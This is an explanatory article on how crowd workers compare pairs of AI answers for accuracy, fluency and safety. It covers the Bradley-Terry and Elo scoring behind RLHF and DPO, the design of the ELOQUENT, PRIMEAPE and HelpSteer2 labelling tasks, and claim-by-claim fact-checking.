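# How crowd workers compare AI answers for accuracy, fluency and safety

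## What a pairwise preference label is and how models are trained on it

In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The recorded result is a preference label. AI developers pay people to make tens of thousands of these comparisons, then use the results to train chatbots and to rank them. Many raters are crowd workers, whom a platform or contractor pays per task or by the hour and who usually lack expertise in the prompt's subject. Raters may judge the answers overall or on a named criterion such as accuracy (whether an answer is true, and faithful to any source text), fluency (whether it is clear and natural to read) or safety (whether it avoids harm or offence).

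*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A 20-year-old man asks Reddit for advice about the first date of his life. Tomorrow he is cycling to the beach with someone he met at a festival a few days ago. He mentions a girlfriend of three years, but says that no actual dating happened. In his own summary, he calls it a "First date after 3 years in a relationship" and says he is terrified. In a language model's summary, he is going on his first ever date, cycling to the beach, feels a bit nervous and excited, and wants tips on what to do and bring.

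Both summaries are easy to read. A rater who cares about faithfulness to the post would probably choose the model's version, because the poster's own summary leaves out that he has never been on a date. A rater who wants brevity might prefer the poster's. If the rater picks the model's version, the data set gains one row containing the post, the two summaries and a label showing which summary the rater chose, but not the reason for the choice.

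Public data sets often store such rows in an even simpler form. PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset*, a documentation page for software that loads preference data, describes columns named "chosen" and "rejected". Raters often give more detail than this. In some interfaces, they also rate how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points. But according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, almost everyone reduces the result to chosen and rejected before training, so "slightly better" and "far better" produce the same row.

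Developers also have to decide how to handle comparisons with no winner. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side and discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes the chatbot Sparrow, DeepMind let raters mark every option as bad and treated that verdict as a loss to an imaginary extra answer of average quality.

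A label's meaning also depends on the question workers were asked. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic asked crowd workers to pick the more helpful answer in ordinary conversations, but the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen answer was therefore the better one in the first data set and the worse one in the second.

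### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Raters compare two answers instead of scoring each one out of five because they differ on what a four means. Comparison doesn't require a shared scale, and people can often tell which of two answers is better when they could not have written either. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and found that comparisons were easier to give than scores in some domains and just as useful for learning what people wanted. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average.

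Machine translation researchers had already spent decades on the problem. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the ALPAC report of 1966 defined separate measures of "intelligibility" and "fidelity", which are similar to today's fluency and accuracy. By 2006, evaluators in the field's main annual evaluation, run by the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), gave translations one mark out of five for fluency and another for adequacy, meaning how much of the original meaning survived.

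The next year's organisers compared scoring translations for fluency and adequacy with ranking them in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007). They collected over 81,000 judgements from more than 100 people. The scoring scales had vague labels (a translation could preserve "most" or "much" of the meaning), and judges had no guidance on how many errors separated one level from the next. Many made up their own rules. The researchers measured agreement between judges with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.25 for fluency scores and 0.23 for adequacy scores. When judges ranked up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst, it was 0.37.

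Part of that gap might arise because a ranking of two translations has only three possible outcomes, while a five-point scale has five. The researchers checked this by converting each judge's marks into rankings. Kappa rose only to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy, so asking judges to rank the translations directly did improve agreement. Ranking was also faster, taking 20 seconds per sentence instead of 26. The researchers recommended dropping the scales.

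Ranking was WMT's official method from 2008 to 2016, before the field switched to a continuous slider. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) gives one reason for the change, which is that a ranking shows whether two translations differ but not by how much. Ranking also takes more work as systems are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, as *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) notes. Ten systems make 45 pairs and forty make 780. Ranking had not made judges reliable either. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) noted that judges who saw the same pair twice often contradicted themselves.

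More recent evidence points to a modest advantage for comparison. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time, mark errors in two side by side, and simply pick the better of two. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. For Chinese to English, agreement was 0.22 when translators marked errors one translation at a time, 0.24 when they picked the better one, and 0.25 when they marked errors side by side. For English to German, the figures were 0.235, 0.240 and 0.36. Picking the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, and that saving probably matters more than a small gain in agreement to anyone who needs tens of thousands of labels.

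### Turning choices into scores

Much of what a single comparison leaves out can be recovered from many of them. The usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. As A's lead grows, its chance of winning approaches 100% but never gets there.

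Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 70 prefer A. Putting 0.7 on the left and solving for the difference gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Public leaderboards usually report the same quantity on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and uses powers of ten and a factor of 400:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

One unit of r equals about 174 Elo points, so A leads by 147. Other win rates convert in the same way:

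| Raters preferring A | Score gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 147 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 241 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 798 |

A hundred votes give only a rough estimate of that 147-point lead. If the raters chose independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75 to 220 points.

The formula also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the two gaps add up to 1.69, and A should beat C about 84% of the time. A leaderboard can therefore rank dozens of models even when some pairings have more votes than others. On the site that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes before learning which models wrote them. The site first used online Elo, which updates the ratings after each vote. LMSYS's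 *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post from the site's operators, announced a switch to fitting the Bradley-Terry model, which gave much more stable ratings.

A leaderboard gives one score to each model. Training needs something finer, a score for each individual answer.

### From labels to a trained model

Developers cannot collect 100 votes on every answer a chatbot might give, so they use a reward model. This is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, its estimate of r. Training a language model to produce answers that score highly is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

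Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that the approach could work with a reasonable amount of human effort. Their system learned new behaviours, including a simulated robot's backflip, from about an hour of human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to text, using 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only to imitate human summaries.

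OpenAI then applied the method to general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The researchers trained the models, called InstructGPT, in three steps.

The contractors first wrote good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate those answers. This step used about 13,000 prompts.

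Contractors then compared answers to about 33,000 prompts. To save time, each contractor ranked between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of four answers produces six pairwise labels, and a ranking of nine produces 36. Labels from the same ranking are not independent, however. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt as a group.

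The reward model began as a copy of the imitation-trained language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each label, the training procedure uses the two answers' scores to calculate the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the rater's actual choice, then adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability. In the 70-to-30 example, a score gap of 0.85 gives a penalty of 0.36 each time a rater picks A and 1.20 each time a rater picks B, an average of 0.61. The average is 0.69 with equal scores and 0.73 with an overconfident gap of 2. It is lowest at a gap of exactly ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, so training moves the scores towards the gap that matches the real odds. This can work even when each pair has only one label, because the network applies what it learns from similar pairs.

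The penalty depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a reward of 1.5 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

In the last step the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changed the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. No human judged these answers. The reward also included a deduction for drifting away from the imitation-trained model:

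reward = r − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

The constant β sets the size of the deduction. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as before, the deduction is 2.3 × β. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for using the same term. It keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy.

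Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Many of these contractors had also supplied the training labels, which could bias the result toward InstructGPT, but a separate group who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

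Developers can repeat the cycle, collecting comparisons of the improved model's answers and training again. Bai and colleagues did so roughly every week.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labels but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known result about the reward formula above. For any scores r, the ideal trained model is the old model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives β × ln(new probability / old probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between their scores. The developer can then put the language model's probabilities into the formula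 and train on the labels directly. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger change when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with much simpler implementation and more stable training. DPO does not improve the labels, and in its standard form it still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula.

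### What the formula assumes

The formula represents an answer's quality with one number, but a rater may weigh truth, style, length and tone together, and the weights may change from one prompt to the next. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorted comparisons by the quality that seemed to drive them and computed a separate Elo ranking for each quality. GPT-4 ranked first overall but third for conciseness, where GPT-3.5 ranked first. Google's PaLM 2 ranked sixth overall and fourteenth for conciseness. Preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

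It also assumes that all raters share one scale. The 70-to-30 split could come from 100 people who all find the choice close and lean slightly towards A, or from 70 people who would always choose A and 30 who would always choose B. The fitted gap is 0.85 in both cases, but in the second, a model trained to produce answers like A would disappoint the same 30 people every time. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of raters they weren't trained on. They divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of people in the group left out 69.6% of the time. That is a small drop, but all the contractors had passed the same screening test, and the researchers wrote that they had aligned their language model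 to "a specific group of people" and not to human values in general.

Finally, the formula treats raters' mistakes as random, and as rare when one answer is clearly better. At a score gap of 5, it gives the weaker answer less than a 1% chance of winning. But raters get tired and misclick even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any answer's expected win rate at 95%. With this change, a 70% win rate implies a gap of 0.96 instead of 0.85.

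More labels will average out slips of that kind, but not a habit that most raters share, such as favouring the longer answer, because the reward model learns the habit as if it were quality. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, their models' win rate over the human-written summaries fell by about five percentage points, to around 65% for the larger model. That correction is hard to interpret, since a longer summary can cover more of the post and may deserve to win.

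## Designing the comparison task

The designers of a comparison task choose the question, the answer options, the raters and the checks, and each choice affects what a label means. The organizers of ELOQUENT, a group of research competitions on evaluating language models, made these choices in 2025, when they invited teams to build systems that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how 15 raters compared 1,242 pairs of AI answers to 125 English prompts. For each of five criteria, raters chose one of four options (A is better, B is better, both are good, both are bad) and wrote down their reason.

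*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) later added six more languages and published the raters' guidelines. Most prompts are everyday requests, such as to explain how polar bears stay warm or how to sew on a button, and 25 of the English ones are requests to summarize a news article.

### One question or several

ELOQUENT's raters decided which answer better completed the user's request (relevance) and which was more human-like (naturalness), more truthful, less harmful, and better overall. They had to judge each criterion without considering the others.

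One prompt was to name Chris Tucker's first film. Answer A gave *House Party 3* (1994). Answer B gave *Friday* (1995), then contradicted itself by naming *Panther* (1995). The rater called the answers tied on relevance, naturalness and safety, and preferred A on truthfulness and overall. A single overall question would have produced the same winner, but the label would not have shown that a factual error decided it.

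Rating criteria separately also records trade-offs between them. Butenko, who led the ELOQUENT labelling, gives the example in the post *Modeling human preference* of an answer that is safe but barely relevant because it avoids a disturbing topic. Such conflicts were fairly rare in PRIMEAPE, where raters preferred one answer on one specific criterion and the other answer on another in 225 of 2,205 pairs, about 10%. Ties on truthfulness and safety were so common that there was little room for conflict.

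The main argument against separate criteria is the time they take. ELOQUENT's raters spent 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, including giving reasons, while the contractors of Christiano and colleagues needed a few seconds to compare two video clips. More criteria do not necessarily produce a better reward model either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model trained on ratings of helpfulness alone with one trained on ratings of five qualities. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, the helpfulness model scored 93.0 and the five-quality model 92.4. A developer who only needs one reward score may therefore need only one question, but separate criteria are worth the extra time for someone who needs to know why an answer won.

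### Forced choices and ties

A criterion is useful only if it distinguishes between the answers in some pairs. *Predicting Human Preferences using a Multi-head BERT Classifier* (Andresen, Hyrve and Løvaas, 2025) reports how often raters chose each of the four options in ELOQUENT's development split, a sample of 99 pairs that competitors could use while building their systems. The last column of the table gives the share of ties that Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues report for all 1,242 English pairs, counting "both good" and "both bad" as ties.

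| Criterion | A better | B better | Both good | Both bad | Tied, all 1,242 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 21.2% | 9.1% | 67.7% | 2.0% | 52.4% |
| Naturalness | 51.5% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 7.1% | 46.5% |
| Truthfulness | 6.1% | 6.1% | 85.9% | 2.0% | 85.7% |
| Safety | 1.0% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 96.0% |
| Overall quality | 56.6% | 26.3% | 13.1% | 4.0% | 13.8% |

Raters found a difference in truthfulness in about 178 of the 1,242 pairs and a difference in safety in about 50. The counts are low largely because of the prompts, since a question about sewing on a button, for example, is unlikely to lead to a dangerous answer. The guidelines also told raters to reject any pair in which a model refused to answer. A designer who wants safety labels has to choose prompts that are likely to produce unsafe answers.

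Labels this lopsided also make a poor test of a classifier. Andresen and colleagues trained a small one that matched the raters' safety labels 96% of the time, slightly less than the 97% a program would have scored by always answering "both good".

Removing the tie option is one way to get more decisions from the same pairs. Wang and colleagues did this in HelpSteer2-Preference, a data set of 7,118 comparisons that Nvidia published in 2024. They wanted raters to commit to one answer and look harder for small differences. Most pairs had three to five raters. In 22% of pairs, the raters' choices averaged out to no preference, and the researchers left those pairs out of training. Some raters wrote that the two answers were equal, even though the form had no option for a tie.

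A forced choice also needs a rule for breaking ties. HelpSteer2-Preference instructed raters to pick the shorter answer when they could find no other difference. This rule is sensible, but some of the resulting labels reflect only a difference in length.

Allowing ties can preserve information that a forced choice loses. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes indifference from disagreement. Ten raters who all find two answers equally good agree, while five who strongly prefer A and five who strongly prefer B do not. A forced choice can produce the same five-to-five split in both cases. Ties can also show that two models are close in quality. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors can vote for a tie. The median pair had a tie rate of 11.4%, and closely matched models tied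 more often. However the researchers counted ties, it took thousands of votes to separate the closest models.

Separate options for "both good" and "both bad" are useful because the two cases call for different handling. HelpSteer2-Preference's guidelines include a prompt that asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. The two answers are 8pm and 10pm, but the correct time is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving. If raters had to choose, training on their choice would make a false answer more likely, and if they could only call it a tie, the pair would look the same as one with two correct answers. Wang and colleagues therefore let raters mark both answers as invalid.

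With ELOQUENT's four options, a rater who picks the better of two false answers cannot also report that it is false. A tick box for "still not acceptable" would fix this.

Raters also need to know how big a difference must be to report. PRIMEAPE's raters compared five models' answers to the same 20 everyday prompts in French and in Spanish. They rated the two answers equally natural in 95% of the French pairs and 13% of the Spanish ones. Current models write both languages well, so most of that gap probably comes from what each group of raters thought worth reporting.

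### Strength of preference and ratings

HelpSteer2-Preference's raters chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better". The guidelines tied each level to particular faults, so the strength of a preference roughly indicates the reason for it. "Slightly better" was for matters of taste and small differences in clarity or formatting, when the answers were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. "Much better" was for cases where one answer was correct and the other was not, or where one was far easier to read.

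Wang and colleagues tested two ways of using strength in training instead of discarding it. The first subtracts the strength (1, 2 or 3) from the score gap inside the Bradley-Terry formula, which pushes the scores of a "much better" pair further apart. This did no better than ignoring strength. The second multiplies the training penalty by the strength:

penalty = −strength × ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

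A "much better" label then counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. This raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7.

In the same study, raters first scored each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then compared the two. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. That figure partly reflects the procedure, since people who have just scored two answers are unlikely to prefer the one they scored lower.

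When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so comparison picked up differences too small to change a five-point rating. Wang and colleagues also report that converting ratings into comparisons produced disappointing reward models in early experiments.

They then trained reward models on each kind of label, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

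| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The gap between ratings and weighted comparisons is too small to favour either. Combining them worked best, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. Once a worker has read two long answers, collecting both takes little extra time.

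### Written reasons

ELOQUENT's guidelines called for two or three sentences of reasons on each of the five criteria and banned using AI tools to write them. The reasons came to about 136 words per English pair. That is a lot of writing, and its main benefit is that other people can check the label.

The ELOQUENT Lab's task page includes one full record, in which a rater compares two answers to a question about the capital of Australia. Answer A is one sentence naming Canberra. Answer B also names Canberra, then adds several paragraphs on its location, history and museums. The rater preferred A on everything except safety, where they rated both answers good.

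The rater's reasons cast doubt on two of those labels. On truthfulness, the rater objected to B's statement that Canberra was selected as the capital in 1908. That label is probably wrong, because B's date is defensible. Australia's parliament chose the Yass-Canberra district that year, although the city only got its name in 1913. On naturalness, the rater conceded that B's flow, structure and word choice were natural but marked it down for unnecessary detail. The rater had already marked B down for the same detail under relevance, so one objection decided two labels even though raters were told to judge each criterion independently.

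Reasons have been less useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write out a rater's reason and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a version trained only to name the better answer.

They also had a language model sort the reasons by topic. By its count, 61% discussed correctness, 24% discussed length, and only 6% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance had kept raters focused on substance. But raters swayed by a confident tone may not realise it, and so would not mention it.

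One compromise is to ask for a reason only when the rater picks a winner on accuracy or safety. On the English ELOQUENT pairs, raters would then have given about one reason for every five pairs, instead of five for every pair.

### Choosing, training and paying raters

ELOQUENT's raters were native English speakers with experience of creating data for learning from human feedback. A team leader with a background in computational linguistics checked their work by hand and discussed it with them. The raters earned about $15 an hour on average. These conditions are better than those of ordinary crowd work, so problems in this data are likely to be worse where anonymous workers rush through tasks for a few cents each.

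These comparisons are also expensive. At 12 minutes a pair and $15 an hour, each pair costs $3, and the English data costs about $3,700. At that rate, Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons would cost about $194,000 and take about 13,000 hours. Paying by the task rewards raters for skipping the fact-checking that accuracy labels depend on, even though it looks cheaper.

Before starting, each rater completed five practice tasks and received detailed feedback on each. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) also recommend practice rounds, along with a small pilot study and short tasks to limit fatigue. Researchers can use the pilot to check whether each disagreement comes from a mistake, an unclear instruction or a real difference of opinion. Rewriting the instructions takes much less work at that stage than after raters have labelled thousands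 of pairs.

Butenko limited each rater to 30 tasks a day because some were completing far more than others, and their tastes would have dominated the data. Even with a limit, the raters on a small team can still be similar to one another. Of the 11 PRIMEAPE raters who answered a survey, ten were under 40 and ten had a university degree.

PRIMEAPE's guidelines also told raters to reject a pair if it needed specialist knowledge, if checking the facts would take more than 15 minutes, or if they did not feel confident. This rule prevents guessing, but it also removes the pairs on which accuracy is hardest to judge, so the remaining labels can make raters look more reliable than they would be on difficult questions. Raters rejected only 8 of 1,250 English pairs but 114 of 200 Spanish ones. Designers should record how often each rater rejects pairs and why.

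One person labelled each ELOQUENT pair, so the data cannot show how often a second rater would have agreed. Wang and colleagues paid for three to five raters per pair. On a fixed budget, using more raters per pair means labelling fewer pairs. A reasonable compromise is to give a random sample of the pairs to several raters and the rest to one.

### Answer order and planted checks

Raters may favour an answer because of where it appears on the screen. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second answer won 41.6% of comparisons and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may remember the later answer better, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

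PRIMEAPE's data leans the other way. Excluding ties, raters preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. Andresen and colleagues noticed the same lean in the development split and attributed it to chance in how the organisers ordered the answers. Chance is hard to accept as the explanation for overall quality, where A won 56 times and B won 26. If order were random and made no difference, a split that uneven would appear about once in a thousand times. Some answers appear in several pairs, which makes uneven splits somewhat more likely, but a real effect of position or an uneven assignment of models to positions seems a better explanation.

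Software should randomize the order of the two answers each time it shows a pair, and store that order with the label. Anyone can then check whether workers choose the first answer about half the time.

Randomising the order of the answers prevents raters' preference for a position from helping one model, though it doesn't remove that preference. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer X on its merits, but one time in ten a rater picks whichever answer comes first. X then wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 63% when it comes second. Across random orders it wins 68% of the time, so it still leads, but by slightly less than it should.

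Designers can catch raters who aren't paying attention by planting check items among the real pairs. A check item is a pair for which the designer has already settled the right choice. The Chris Tucker pair would make a good check on accuracy, because one answer is plainly wrong and both are similar in length and style. ELOQUENT had a team leader to read its raters' work, but on an anonymous platform, planted items may be the only way to notice careless rating.

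A test of ten items with a pass mark of eight works fairly well. Someone who picks A or B at random has a 5% chance of passing, while a careful rater who gets 95% of items right has a 99% chance. The items need to look like ordinary pairs, or raters will learn to spot them. They also need to cover each criterion, since a rater who checks grammar carefully may not check facts. The test will detect a bias that careful raters share, such as a preference for long answers, only if the designer builds some items for that purpose, for example by making the longer answer the false one.

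### How wording changes the task

Small differences in wording can change which criterion the same flaw counts against. HelpSteer2-Preference's guidelines treat an incomplete answer as less correct. In ELOQUENT, an answer that covers only half of the request loses on relevance but can still tie on truthfulness. Accuracy labels from the two projects therefore measure different things.

ELOQUENT's raters judged naturalness by choosing the more human-like answer, and some struggled because both usually were. While rating was under way, Butenko's team added advice to look out for phrases that sound like AI, such as "Certainly! Here's…". This changed what naturalness meant, because raters were now partly judging whether a machine seemed to have written the text. That is a poor guide to fluency, since an answer that opens with "Certainly!" can still read well.

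Comparison tasks differ most in how they handle harm. ELOQUENT's raters judged which answer was less harmful for every pair, and nearly always called it a tie. Anthropic's workers picked the more harmful answer at each turn of the harm task, so those conversations tended to get worse. That produced plenty of bad behaviour to study, but Bai and colleagues thought it was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. Raters for PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set from Peking University, compare the same two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so researchers can see when one answer is more helpful but the other is less harmful. They cannot see this within a pair in Anthropic's data, because its helpfulness and harm labels come from separate conversations.

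The question workers are asked greatly affects what a model learns. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one of Anthropic's two data sets did much worse than chance on the other. Their helpfulness question asked for the more "helpful and honest" answer, which left workers to decide how much a false statement should count against a useful reply. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, because they were testing a training method and did not want to prescribe definitions.

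More detailed definitions are not always better. Kraus and Kroll describe a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused so much on getting labellers to agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights. The labels were consistent, but few viewers would have agreed with them. Detailed rules suit accuracy, where raters can look up most of the facts. A short definition and a few examples are safer for offensiveness, which depends on people's backgrounds and beliefs.

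### A model instruction sheet

An instruction sheet for accuracy, fluency and safety could read as follows.

> Read the prompt and both answers, A and B, in full, then compare the answers on accuracy, fluency and safety. Judge each separately, since how well an answer is written doesn't show whether it is true. For accuracy, decide which answer has fewer or less serious false statements. If the prompt includes a source text, check both answers against it. Otherwise, look up names, dates, numbers and anything else you are unsure of. Ignore missing information unless it makes the answer misleading, and do not trust an answer because it sounds confident. For fluency, decide which answer is more grammatical, clearer and more natural to read. Ignore whether it is true, how much it covers and whether it sounds like AI. For safety, decide which answer is less likely to harm or offend the user or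 anyone else, including through what a reader might do after reading it. If both are harmless, choose "both good", even if one is more useful. Your options for each comparison are "A much better", "A slightly better", "B slightly better", "B much better", "both good", "both bad" and "cannot judge". Choose "both good" or "both bad" only if you cannot point to a difference that would matter to a reader. If the winner is itself false, hard to read or harmful, also tick "still not acceptable". When you pick a winner on accuracy or safety, copy the words that decided it and explain the problem in one sentence. For accuracy, also link to the source you used. Do not use AI tools to judge the answers or write your reasons. If a pair needs specialist knowledge or more than 15 minutes of checking, skip it and tell us why. We pay for the time you spend on skipped pairs. You may stop at any time if the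 content upsets you.

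## Judging accuracy

An accurate answer is true and, where the prompt includes a source text, faithful to that text. Raters also call an answer accurate when it is consistent with itself or when it responds to what the user meant. An answer can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so the instructions have to tell raters which ones count.

Truth and faithfulness conflict when the source text is wrong. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 350 metres, when it is actually 330. A faithful summary would repeat the error, and changing the figure to 330 would misreport the article. Workers should usually judge a summary by its faithfulness, because the user asked what the article contains. The best summary would give the article's figure and point out the mistake.

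Internal consistency is the easiest of the four to check. If an answer gives 1998 as the year a company opened and 2015 as the year of its twentieth anniversary, a rater can tell without looking anything up that at least one of those dates is wrong.

Misunderstood requests are harder to classify. A user who asks how many people live in Georgia might mean the US state or the country. If the user meant the state, an answer that gives the country's population and says so is true but unhelpful. The same number, unexplained, would leave the user with a false belief. A workable rule is to count a misunderstanding against accuracy when it would create a false belief, and against relevance otherwise.

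### Checking an answer claim by claim

A rater judging whether a whole paragraph is true will probably check only some of it. Fact-checkers therefore break an answer into claims, each of which can be true or false on its own. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues did this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), using 170 answers from eleven language models to questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media. The answers averaged 11.3 claims each.

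A language model split the answers into claims, replacing pronouns with names and restoring missing details such as dates so that each claim made sense alone. Three professional annotators then compared every claim with web pages that the researchers had collected from approved sites, such as those of government bodies, companies and newspapers. They labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the page and passage on which they based the label.

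The annotators judged each claim as of a fixed date, because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time. For example, an answer that names a company's chief executive may be true when a model writes it but false by the time a rater checks it. Anyone collecting accuracy labels should store the date with each label.

Workers also marked whether each claim directly answered the question. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. It is, so an answer that begins by saying there is normally a fee is wrong about what the user asked. A mistake about what the hospital charges afterwards would matter less.

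Checking claims separately misses errors that come from combining them. A biography that mixes facts about two people with the same name is false as a whole, even though each claim is true of one of them. Raters should reread the full answer after checking its parts.

Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 checking each claim, or roughly $170 for two average answers, compared with about $3 for a pair of answers in the ELOQUENT project. The difference is partly because three people judged each claim, while one person labelled each ELOQUENT pair.

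Checking is also slow, and finding evidence takes most of the time. In a trial for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), annotators who had to find their own sources needed over four hours for one answer of about 400 words. The freelance fact-checkers hired for *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) took only three to five minutes per paragraph, each already split into about 21 facts. That is around 11 seconds per fact, which leaves little time for searching.

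Faithfulness is easier to check because the source is on the screen, but it still takes careful reading. According to *HAGRID* (2023), judging whether quoted passages supported an answer took three to five times as long as judging whether the answer was useful.

A rater who only has to pick the more accurate of two answers can skip the claims that appear in both, since these can't affect the choice. The rater can also start with the claims that directly answer the question. In the Japanese data these made up a quarter of all claims, or about three per answer, so a rater would check about six claims across both answers instead of 23. But 180 of the 250 refuted claims were not direct answers, and a rater who stopped there would miss them.

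Raters who check only a few claims at random often miss errors. If one of an answer's eleven claims is false, a rater who checks three has a 27% chance of checking the false one.

### What crowd workers notice

Few crowd workers check answers this thoroughly. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied which errors workers notice and how much those errors affect their overall ratings. The researchers collected 900 answers to prompts that asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and people wrote the rest.

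One group of workers marked whether each answer contained any of ten types of error:

- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- overstepping a chatbot's role, for example by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions about format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request, which is a failure of faithfulness
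- self-contradiction

A separate group rated the same answers from one to five for overall quality, using whatever standards they thought important. Both groups saw answers in pairs but scored each one individually, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people choose between two answers.

The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered an answer's overall rating. They used lasso regression, which gives a weight of zero to predictors that add little. Six of the ten types received a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. The four types with zero weight were the rarest, occurring in about 1% of answers or fewer. They included harmful content and bad grammar, so the study can't show how much workers care about either.

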